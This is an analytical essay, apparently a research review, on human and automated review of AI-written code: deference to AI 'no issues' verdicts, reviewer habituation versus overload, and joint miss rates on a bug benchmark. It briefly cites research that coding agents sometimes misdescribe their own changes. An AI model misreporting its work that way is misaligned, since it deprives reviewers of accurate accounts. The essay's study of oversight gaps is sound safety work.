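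That conclusion may be too pessimistic. A person can read at the same pace and then stop to think about a difficult line, which would lengthen the time but not shorten the jumps. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs. But the label also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that instruction in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code, so the extra time may partly reflect the extra information. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure who found them, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra time helped.

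In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) looked at decisions instead. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws in Java programs and asked them to choose between two possible patches for each. AI had written every patch, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and AI the other, and let them choose again.

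The researchers analyzed data from 93 participants, after excluding people who didn't consent to its use or who failed most of the attention checks. Participants switched 17.2% of the time when told their choice was AI-written, compared with 6.5% when told it was human-written. The difference came entirely from the students. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either description, although a group of 14 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

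The students were asked to choose again right after learning where the patches came from, which may have suggested to them that this information ought to matter. Even so, about 73% of the explanations for the final choice didn't mention where the patches came from. The researchers had also checked that both patches fixed the flaw, so switching between them is evidence of a preference, but not of better or worse reviewing.

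Rahman and colleagues summarise three other experiments, whose results are mixed:

- Among 37 students, changes with a machine's name on them were accepted slightly less often. The supposed author was an older repair program, not a modern AI agent.
- In a laboratory study with 28 participants, telling people that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.
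- In the largest, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

The last result suggests that complexity could matter more than who wrote the code. It would also fit the difficulty human reviewers have with large changes.

### A label is not a verdict

All of these experiments concern labels showing who wrote the code. A machine-cleared change instead comes with a verdict that the code is acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a label doesn't verify the code or establish that it is faulty. A label may also lose its effect when nearly every change has one, as at companies where AI writes most of the code.

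A reviewer may read a change more warily on seeing that AI wrote it, but may also relax on seeing that an automated reviewer approved it. On many teams, both messages appear on the same page. Someone can distrust an AI's code and still trust its criticism, so evidence that people are wary of AI authors doesn't show that they won't defer to AI reviewers.

Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues said that passing tests reassured them less when AI had written the code, so reviewers might also discount an automated approval. But the eye-tracking participants also said that they read labelled code more thoroughly, and their eye movements showed little sign of it. What reviewers say about their own caution is therefore weak evidence of what they do when a tool approves a change.

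A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give reviewers the shop's invoice change and randomly vary whether the page shows that an automated reviewer found no issues, shows that one has yet to run, or doesn't mention one. They would then count how many people in each group open `mail.py` and find the defect. Including changes without defects would show whether the "no issues" verdict makes people less suspicious in general or worse at telling good code from bad.

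A search of recent research found no code review experiment that assigned a "no issues found" verdict at random. Tufano and colleagues came close by accident, because GPT-4's review reported nothing wrong with one of their programs, a Python stopwatch containing four planted issues. The paper doesn't separately analyse the reviews that started from that verdict, and there would have been too few to support a conclusion.

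This is a serious gap, because when the automated reviewer misses everything in a change, the person reviewing it sees a clean verdict. The mammogram studies make it plausible that people search less after a clean verdict, and that an explicit all-clear is worse than no message. Neither those studies nor the experiments with code show how much q would fall. Nearly all of the experiments with code lasted only an hour or two, too short to show whether people change over months, as *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that they do. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people see the machine's review only after finishing their own, which would avoid the problem but give up any time that automated review might save.

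## Whether reviewers check less as they approve more AI-written code

Records from GitHub and from one large software team cover months or years, unlike the experiments. They show that people approve AI-written changes more readily with experience and let more changes through without a comment. It is much harder to tell whether people also read too little, because the records don't include what a reviewer looked at or how many defects the changes contained.

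### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier half of each person's code reviews with the later half. The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of changes that AI coding agents submitted to GitHub projects. The study covers 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these changes between January and July 2025.

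Approvals made up 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves and 36.8% in the later ones. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often than before, 28% less often and 20% equally often. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so one extra approval changes their rate in either half by about 12 percentage points. One person's shift therefore means little, but the overall rise across 400 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

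The researchers also put each person's reviews in chronological order, divided them into ten equal parts, and pooled the matching parts across people. An inline comment is one attached to particular lines of code.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
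| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%, and the median time from opening a change to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 hours in the later ones. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, with changes waiting longer in the queue and people spending less time reading them.

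An AI wrote all of these changes, but an automated reviewer had not necessarily approved them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes from the same dataset. About three-quarters of those that a person had visibly reviewed also had review comments from an AI agent. Many of the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' analysis had therefore probably seen an automated review too, but the analysis doesn't separate them from those who hadn't, or record what the automated reviewer concluded.

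### What approvals, comments and waiting times measure

A higher approval rate can mean fewer rounds of review per change, with no increase in the share of changes that people accept, because a person can review the same change several times. If a colleague comments twice on the shop's invoice change and then approves it, one of the three reviews is an approval, or 33%. If the next change needs only one comment before approval, the rate rises to 50%, although the colleague approved both changes.

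*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which used the same dataset, provides some evidence for this. The share of Copilot's changes that projects merged stayed roughly flat over eleven weeks. Yet in Yu and colleagues' study, people who reviewed Copilot's changes had the largest rise in approval rate of any group, at 9.1 points. The comparison is loose because the two papers selected changes differently.

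The drop in comments may also be partly arithmetic, because people who approve a change often leave no inline comments. If approvals never included any, all the comments in the table would come from the other reviews, which would average 1.40 comments each in the first tenth and 1.37 in the last. The larger share of approvals would then explain nearly the whole 22% drop. Some approvals do include comments, so this overstates the effect. Still, much of the drop could result from the rise in approvals, whereas Yu and colleagues treat it as separate evidence that people were making less effort. The same problem affects their finding that reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments (a correlation of −0.556).

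People also comment for reasons other than reporting defects. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on the AI-written changes gave instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on the human-written changes. Someone who learns to give an agent clearer instructions at the start will need fewer of these comments later.

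Other reviewers may have stopped using their comments to teach. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) analysed further answers from 239 practitioners, apparently the same people as in the trust survey described in the previous section. Asked how AI authorship changes the way they communicate, 28% of those who gave a substantive answer described a shift from mentoring towards blunter, more businesslike feedback. One had stopped writing "long educational comments" on what looked like unedited AI output. A reviewer like this could write far fewer words and still find every defect they used to find.

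When a reviewer approves a change without commenting, GitHub's record doesn't show whether they read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or approved it without reading it.

Waiting time mostly reflects how long a change sits in the queue. A review submitted after 13.5 hours may have involved five minutes of reading or an hour. In the survey, 13% of respondents said they now review AI-written changes last, which would lengthen the wait without affecting how carefully they read.

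### Better code, earned trust, overload or habit

Even if scrutiny did fall, habituation is only one possible reason. The code may have improved, leaving less to object to. Reviewers may have learned that the code was usually good and sensibly spent less time on it. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have become habituated, approving out of habit and no longer checking properly, regardless of the code's quality.

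Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that better code is the explanation. The median size of a change stayed about the same, so later changes were not obviously easier. In a regression for each reviewer, the number of reviews they had already done predicted approval, while the calendar date contributed almost nothing. If the agents had been improving for everyone, the date should have mattered more.

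The regression is less convincing than it seems because a person's review count and the date always rise together, and around 17 reviews per person provide little data to separate their effects. A reviewer who also gives the agent its tasks may also learn with experience which tasks it does well and how to describe them, which would improve the code even if the agent stayed the same.

Among people who reviewed changes by more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. It would be a coincidence if three companies' products had improved by about the same amount, so a change in the reviewers seems more likely to be the cause. But this comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and for a fourth agent, Cursor, the rate fell by 10.3 points across ten pairs.

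Merge rates don't show whether the code improved. Pinna and colleagues found a steady rise only for Devin, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that rates fluctuated from quarter to quarter with no consistent trend. Merge rates also depend on how strict reviewers are, so a rise could reflect looser review rather than better code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-checking tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality.

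To find out whether people had simply become more lenient, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes from the same projects. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of AI-written changes and 37.8% of reviews of human-written ones. By June, the AI-written changes were about 10 points ahead. They reached 41.7% in July, whereas the human-written changes had fallen to 29.1% in June. (The July figure for human-written changes is even lower, but it comes from only 207 reviews.)

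This suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but the monthly figures don't follow the same agents over time. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues used, Devin's changes begin in December 2024, while those from Codex and Copilot begin in mid-May 2025. The January rate therefore probably describes Devin alone, and the summer rate a mix of products. The figures don't follow the same reviewers either, since only 26 had enough reviews of AI-written changes in both periods. Getting used to AI also wouldn't explain why people became stricter with their colleagues, so the mix of projects or changes may have shifted.

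### How much trust had the agents earned?

Yu and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have approved more but inspected each change as thoroughly as before. As they partly concede, a reviewer with good reason to think defects are rare should spend less time looking for them. The important question is whether reviewers cut back by more than the code's record justified.

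For most of these reviewers, that record was short. The median was 17 reviews, about a third of them approvals, so a typical reviewer approved around six changes. Even if all six turned out well, the true share of faulty changes could be high. If 39% of changes were faulty, one reviewer in 20 would still see six good ones in a row. Reviewers also learn from looking for defects and finding none, but they learn little this way if they aren't looking hard. They may also never hear about the defects they miss.

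Reviewers also seem to have relaxed about equally towards agents with different records. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Compared with human-written changes, projects reverted Codex's about half as often and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Yet among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by almost the same amount for both, when it should have risen much more for Codex if trust depended on quality. This is only weak evidence against well-calibrated trust, because the groups were small and an individual reviewer can't easily see an agent's overall revert rate.

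The survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests that some reviewers check more, not less. Of the 200 people who described a real change in how they review, 62.5% said they had adopted deeper checks, such as running the code themselves or reading the tests closely. One used to glance over routine test code and now gives it "maximum scrutiny". These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking experiment gives some reason to doubt them. The GitHub records don't directly contradict them, though, because they don't show whether reviewers ran the code on their own computers.

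### Whether the wording of comments reveals habituation

Reviewers who read less carefully might write vaguer or more repetitive comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), using 10,104 inline comments from the same 400 reviewers. They measured how varied and predictable each comment's wording was, how often it referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or requested an action.

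None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The share of comments that asked or requested something went from 73.3% in the first tenth to 70.7% in the last, and the average length went from 17.6 words to 17.5. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per review, but the comments seem to have been about as specific as before. This is slight evidence against the idea that reviewers were losing interest, although someone who skims most changes could still write good comments on the few they read properly.

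The researchers then used a language model to convert each comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each person, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier and later comments separately and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they put each person's comments in random order. People's comments had therefore changed over time, each person's in a different direction.

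Yu, Liu and Zhang describe this drift as a usable signal of habituation, but a change of subject could produce it just as well. If someone comments on payment code in March and on a search page in June, the two averages will be far apart however carefully the person reads. Shuffling mixes the two subjects, which brings the averages closer. To show that the drift reflects less careful review, the researchers would need to compare it with something like the number of defects each person missed.

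They also trained a small classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a person's sequence. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". Its F1 score, which combines how many of the later comments it finds with how often its "later" predictions are right, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later". A team that used it to monitor reviewers would get many false alarms, and an alarm would mean only that someone's comments resembled their later ones.

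The researchers tested which change came first and found that shifts in approval rate predicted later shifts in how often comments referred to code, with little sign of the reverse. So even if the wording of comments is informative, it would probably change too late to serve as an early warning. The paper also finds that approvals rose, but it uses the same reviews, so this isn't independent evidence of the rise.

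### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it was labelling about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

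The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its level then. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
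| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that people commented on fell from 39% to 21% while the company was merging far more code. If the percentages and the volume are measured from the same starting point, people were commenting on about two-thirds more changes in total than before. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

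This pattern fits overload well. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and to have approved the extra changes without comment. If they had lost interest in reviewing, the number of commented reviews per person would probably have fallen too. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, which suggests that this pressure is widespread.

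He and his colleagues also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merge. They were no less likely to be reviewed by a person. So although reviewers at this company commented on a smaller share of all changes, they were not noticeably easier on AI-written code than on other code. The comparison is limited because the researchers don't know how the company applied the label, and by the end few changes lacked it.

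The company's overall time from first commit to merge recovered mainly because more changes bypassed commented review. The company didn't find a way to do careful reviews faster. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before volume took off, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Towards the end, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

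This is the closest evidence in these records on changes that a machine has cleared, since an automated reviewer read most of the code while human comments became rarer. People may have left small problems to the tool and concentrated on larger ones, which would be a sensible division of labour. They may also have assumed that a change was fine because the tool had found nothing. He and colleagues don't compare changes that the tool cleared with ones it criticised, so their figures are consistent with both explanations.

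### Did more defects get through?

If the thinner review let through more defective AI-written code, its authors should have spent more time repairing it. He and colleagues checked whether the author of each merged change submitted a bug fix to the same codebase within the next seven days. Authors did this 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they may have just been busier. After accounting for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points over seven days and 0.6 points over 14 days, both consistent with chance.

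This makes a large burst of repair work unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. Authors submitted some bug fix within a week of 45.5% of changes. Most of these fixes probably had nothing to do with the change before them, but the researchers couldn't separate them out because they had no data on which files each fix touched. The margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so AI-labelled changes could have caused an additional fix in about two of every 100 cases without the analysis detecting it.

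*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked in open-source projects for later changes that repaired a specific earlier one. It found verified fixes within 30 days for 4.5% of merged AI-written changes. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects, which implies a rate of about 2.8% for the human-written ones. That difference of 1.7 points would fit within the company study's margin, so the two results may not conflict.

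The company analysis also leaves out any fix by someone other than the original author, any fix that took longer than two weeks and any defect that nobody noticed. If the shop's invoices silently failed to go out, bills might go unpaid for a month before anyone looked at the code, and a colleague might then fix it.

More importantly, the analysis compares AI-labelled changes with other changes merged under the same strained review process. If overloaded reviewers were missing more defects in both groups, the analysis could still find no difference between the groups. The result is therefore evidence about whether AI-written code needed more repair than other code, but it provides little evidence about whether less scrutiny let more defects through.

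A comparison over time would be more useful here. The share of the company's changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring. But the total number of changes had tripled, so the number of reverts could still have grown. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or creating new ones.

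### Review at AI developers

The effects of AI-written code might appear early at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff understand the work they are responsible for. As background, it compares activity in 2,135 public codebases from 224 AI developers in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with activity in the nine months to June 2026. By the last quarter of that period, at least 17% of changes showed traces of an AI tool.

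Humans still review most AI-written changes. In June 2026, 71.2% of them had a human review, compared with 78.8% of changes without traces of AI. The rate for changes without traces of AI was about the same in early 2024, at 77–78%. The gap between the two groups almost disappears when the researchers weight each codebase by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes, which gives 78.1% for AI-written changes and 78.2% for the rest. So the gap probably comes from a few busy codebases that review less and use more AI, rather than from reviewers treating AI-written changes differently.

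The main exception is a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, far more than most people could write by hand. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 19.8% in June 2026. The decline was smaller in codebases that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some may run older kinds of automation.

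Reviewers have been leaving fewer comments per line on all kinds of change. In early 2024, they left 3.96 inline comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, this had fallen by 54% to 1.82 for changes without traces of AI, and by 64% to 1.44 for AI-written ones. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

Much of the drop, however, comes from larger changes. The same tables imply that the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, and that the average AI-written one was about 770 lines in June 2026. Comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, and were almost the same for AI-written changes as for the rest. Some of the added lines may also need little reading, because the counts include files that programs generate automatically.

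Even so, a reviewer who leaves slightly fewer comments on a change that is 60% longer is probably checking each line less closely. This happened on changes both with and without traces of AI use, which makes it harder to attribute to reviewers growing used to AI authors, although many of the changes without traces were probably AI-assisted too. As with the company's records, it seems more likely that reviewers are spreading limited attention over more code.

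### Telling earned trust from complacency

The number of defects that reach users can fall even as reviewers become careless, so counting them is not a reliable way to tell whether reviewers are checking less. The table gives an invented example in which an agent's code improves over a year.

| Per 100 changes | Defective changes | Share the reviewer catches | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
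| First month | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| A year later, equally careful | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| A year later, less careful | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

In both later cases, the reviewer objects less often, approves more changes and misses fewer defects than in the first month. The careless reviewer appears to have improved on all three measures, even though a careful one would have let through three fewer defects. Telling them apart requires knowing how many defects the changes contained before the person reviewed them. None of the studies of real reviewing described here measured this.

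A fall in the share of defects caught would still not prove complacency, because a reviewer with limited time may reasonably decide to read safe changes quickly. Someone who trusts an agent for good reasons would read less where its record is strong, such as in routine updates, but keep reading closely where defects are common or serious, whereas a complacent reviewer would read less everywhere. Researchers could tell the two apart if they knew the defect rate for each agent and kind of change, which files the reviewer opened, and how long they spent on them.

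Distinguishing overload from habituation requires separate data on workload. If overload is the problem, reviewers should catch more defects in quiet weeks than in busy ones, whereas habituated reviewers should still check less when the queue is short. The comparison would have to follow the same reviewers and account for the difficulty of the changes they reviewed. If the shop's reviewer opened `mail.py` on quiet days but not on busy ones, the shop would need to reduce the queue. If the reviewer had stopped opening it even on quiet days after months of uneventful approvals, a shorter queue would not be enough.

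## Which defects get past both reviewers

If a human reviewer stops opening `mail.py`, a defect in that file gets through only if the automated reviewer misses it too. Using both reviewers adds little protection against carelessness by either one unless they tend to overlook different defects.

### How misses combine

The *joint miss rate* is the share of defects that both reviewers miss:

joint miss rate = (automated reviewer's miss rate × person's miss rate) + covariance

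The *covariance* measures how much the two reviewers tend to miss the same defects. When it is zero, their misses are independent, so if each misses 40% of defects, 16% get past both. More get past both when the covariance is positive, and fewer when it is negative.

Reviewers can miss the same defects even if they never influence each other. Suppose half of the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall, so if their misses were independent across all defects, 16% would get past both. Instead, 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones get past both, an average of 25%. If the defects that were hard for one reviewer were easy for the other, only 7% would get past both.

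The theory behind this predates AI reviewers. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gave each fault its own probability of escaping each detection method. It proved that using one method twice can never catch more faults than it would if the two passes missed faults independently, because the same faults are hard to find both times. Two different methods can do better than that if each tends to find what the other misses.

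They tried the model on an experiment with railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for planted faults by reading the code and 36 others by testing it. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, so if their misses were independent, 22% of the faults would get past both a reader and a tester. The model's estimate was 18%, compared with 25% for two readers and 33% for two testers. One fault, for example, was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. In a second program the covariance was slightly positive, but a reader and a tester together still missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers.

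### The four outcomes on CRBugBench

CRBugBench, the benchmark of confirmed bugs, provides the data to fill in the four boxes for people and an AI agent. People caught half of its open-source bugs during review, and the other half were found only after the merge. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people caught, so both caught 39.8% of those open-source bugs. The other boxes are calculated the same way.

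| | People caught it in review | People missed it in review |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 caught it | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Opus 5 missed it | 10.2% | 17.9% |

Together, Opus 5 and human reviewers caught 82.1% of the bugs. Opus 5 missed 28.1% and people missed 50%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 14.05%. The actual joint miss rate is 17.9%, which makes the covariance 3.85 percentage points. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people caught and 35.8% of those that people missed, so bugs that are hard for people tend to be harder for the agent too. But the overlap is far from complete, since the joint miss rate would be 28.1% if people had missed every bug that Opus 5 missed.

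The same calculation for older models shows how the joint miss rate changes as agents improve.

| Agent | Agent's miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Share of the agent's misses that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 26.1% | 31.8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 36% |

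The last column gives a better estimate of q than the 50% of defects that people catch overall, because q is the chance that a reviewer finds a defect the automated checks missed. The choice of estimate matters in borderline cases. In the earlier example, the shop's invoice change carried $150 of expected harm and a review cost $50. With q at 36%, the review prevents $54 of expected harm, only $4 more than it costs.

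All these figures assume that somebody reads the agent's first five findings. If the author reads only the top one, the joint miss rate for Opus 5 rises to 31.9%, and if they read ten, it falls to 15.7%.

### What carelessness costs

Suppose reviewers become less careful and lose a fraction k of the bugs they used to catch, spread evenly over all kinds. Losing a bug that the agent also catches costs nothing. Losing one that only a person would have caught lets it through, so the share of bugs that escape is

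17.9% + 10.2% × k

With careful review, 179 of every 1,000 bugs escape. That would rise to 230 if reviewers caught half as many bugs, and to 281 if they stopped reviewing altogether, an increase of 102 over careful review.

However, the bugs that reviewers stop catching may not be a random sample. Someone who mostly follows the agent's comments would still catch the bugs it flags but miss the others, which are the only ones where a human reviewer makes a difference. Missing just a fifth of the bugs they would otherwise catch could then let as many bugs through as having no human review.

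### How much weight the 17.9% can bear

Since the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, the real joint miss rate could be higher.

People's 50% share also comes from the benchmark's design, since Yang and colleagues took equal numbers of bugs from before and after the merge. They say their search found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but this depends partly on how many comments and fixes they sampled from each project. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved in 54% of reviews. That is close to 50%, although it counts reviews rather than bugs. If Opus 5 always missed 35.8% of the bugs people miss, the joint miss rate would be 7.2% for a team whose human reviewers catch 80% of bugs and 28.6% for one whose reviewers catch 20%.

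Some of the bugs counted as missed by human reviewers may be in changes that nobody read. Yang and colleagues don't describe checking whether a person reviewed each change before it introduced a bug. If many of the changes had no human review, human reviewers would catch more bugs than it appears from the table.

Errors in the benchmark could also create a false overlap. Of the 40 tasks the researchers inspected, three (7.5%) were invalid. Bugs found after the merge are more prone to such errors because the researchers may have traced them to the wrong change, where no agent could find them. If all the invalid tasks were in that half and Opus 5 failed every one, its recall on the valid tasks in that half would be about 76%, close to its 79.6% on bugs that people caught. Most of the covariance would then disappear. This assumption is extreme and based on three tasks, but the possibility makes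 the evidence for a shared weakness thinner than the table suggests.

Finally, the human reviewers had not seen Opus 5's comments, which might have pointed them towards a bug or away from it. The table combines the results of two separate reviews, so it is only a rough guide to a pipeline in which one reviewer reads the other's output.

### Where people and agents differ

Yang and colleagues also added the human results to their regression, to test whether any kind of bug is relatively easier for people than for agents. An odds ratio above 1 means people do relatively better on that kind of bug. The ratio was 2.702 for maintainability bugs, 0.450 for severe bugs and 0.591 for reliability bugs. Where an agent has a 50% chance of catching a bug, an otherwise equally good person would have a 73% chance if the bug concerned maintainability, 31% if it was severe and 37% if it concerned reliability.

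Differences like these make a pair of reviewers effective. In the railway experiment, the students who read the code missed 70% of the faults involving train routes and 33% of the rest, while the testers missed 29% and 55%. The covariance on CRBugBench is positive overall, so any benefit from such differences must be smaller than the effect of bugs that are hard for everyone to find.

The way bugs enter the benchmark probably exaggerates the contrast. A bug counts as one that people missed only if somebody later reported it and developers fixed it. Users report crashes, but they can't report a confusing function they have never seen. The data therefore includes the maintainability problems that human reviewers caught but omits most of the ones they missed. The bias runs the other way for severe bugs, because people are more likely to report a severe bug that escapes review than a mild one.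 Agents reviewed both halves of the benchmark, so their results don't have this problem. People may still be better at judging maintainability, the subject of most of their comments, but the size of their advantage is doubtful.

### Which defects probably escape both

Nobody seems to have published what kinds of bugs make up the 17.9%, which would be the most useful thing to know about it. Yang and colleagues have the data, since these are the roughly 179 post-merge bugs that Opus 5 missed, but they report how a bug's features affect detection across the whole benchmark. So although the joint miss rate was measured, the types of defect below are inferred from what is known about each reviewer separately.

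**Defects that need project knowledge or a running system.** Agents do much worse when a bug isn't visible in the diff. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people also found defects much harder to spot when the evidence was outside the code they were inspecting. The inference that both miss these defects is the best supported of the five, because agents and people were each tested directly, though not on the same defects.

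Running the software would catch some of these defects. In a task from GitExtensions, a program for working with Git, Opus 5 installed the development tools and ran a build to prove that a file was missing from the finished product. A person would have had to do something similar, and few reviewers build a release to approve a change.

Project knowledge is different because some people have it. The colleague who took the mail company's phone call will notice that the shop's new code doesn't wait a minute between attempts. The code looks fine to anyone else, including the agent. Whether the missing wait gets past both reviewers therefore depends on which colleague reviews the change.

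Defects in large, mixed changes may get past both reviewers. Agents are less likely to catch a bug in a larger change, and people's comments become less useful as a change touches more files. Yang and colleagues tested whether each feature mattered differently for people and agents, and they mention no such difference for size. This is consistent with large changes hurting both about equally, but it doesn't show how many defects both missed.

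Records from after the merge offer some support. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared merged AI-written changes within the same project. It found that a change with ten times as many commits (the separate saved steps that make up a change) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair within 30 days. Many commits can mean that a change was big or that its author struggled to get it right. The study doesn't establish who reviewed those changes, so some defects may have escaped because nobody reviewed the code.

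Measurements show that agents are weak at catching **new bugs inside bug fixes**, but it is mostly a guess that people are too. A reviewer of a bug fix naturally asks whether the old problem is gone, and may stop there. People probably make this mistake, but we lack evidence that they make it more often with bug fixes than with new features.

**Code that matches a wrong description.** A wrong description misled every model in the Selenium task described earlier, and human reviewers depend on descriptions too. Yang and colleagues don't say whether people caught that bug before the merge, so even this case can't be counted as one that both reviewers missed. AI authors may make the problem more common. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes.

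A reviewer's own expectations can have the same effect as a wrong description. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review AI-written fixes for bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. Developers had fixed these bugs publicly years ago, and Claude Opus 5.5 often seemed to remember the official solution. It accepted 34 of 48 wrong fixes (71%) in reviews where that memory was decisive, compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the other reviews. Harder bugs might explain the difference, but wrong fixes may also have looked right because they resembled the remembered one. An experienced colleague who has seen a similar fix could make the same mistake.

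Missing code and unstated requirements can get past both reviewers because a reviewer has to think of what isn't there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this argument about specifications that list everything a program should accept. Checking whether a listed item belongs takes one question, whereas finding an omitted item means coming up with it. When asked for omissions, one large model proposed an average of 5.46 wrong additions per item.

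*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a patch that failed the official test because its author overlooked that Python treats the number 1 and the value `True` as equal.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers often accepted incomplete work. All 90 fixes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a check of the results. Three Claude models each reviewed every fix at three levels of effort. Even the best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78%.

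These rates may be unfair to the reviewers. The models saw only the original bug report and the code, and for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the stricter test checked behaviour that the report may not have required. The report clearly required it in only six cases. Opus 5.5 itself made these judgements, and no person has repeated them. Some of the "wrong" fixes may therefore have been acceptable. In other cases, the requirement was real but appeared only in the official solution, which the reviewers could not see.

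No people reviewed the same fixes, so the study can't show how many defects both reviewers would have missed. There is some evidence that people are better at noticing what is absent. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%. The result may not carry over to code, because these files are prose and the percentages measure what reviewers commented on, not what share of the defects they found. If it does carry over, only people catch some cases of missing code, and a team that drops human review would miss more of these cases than an average over all bugs suggests.

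### When AI writes the code and reviews it

Many of CRBugBench's changes predate coding agents, so its four-way table provides little evidence about what happens when the author and the automated reviewer are similar models. A model that misunderstands something while writing code might misunderstand it again while reviewing.

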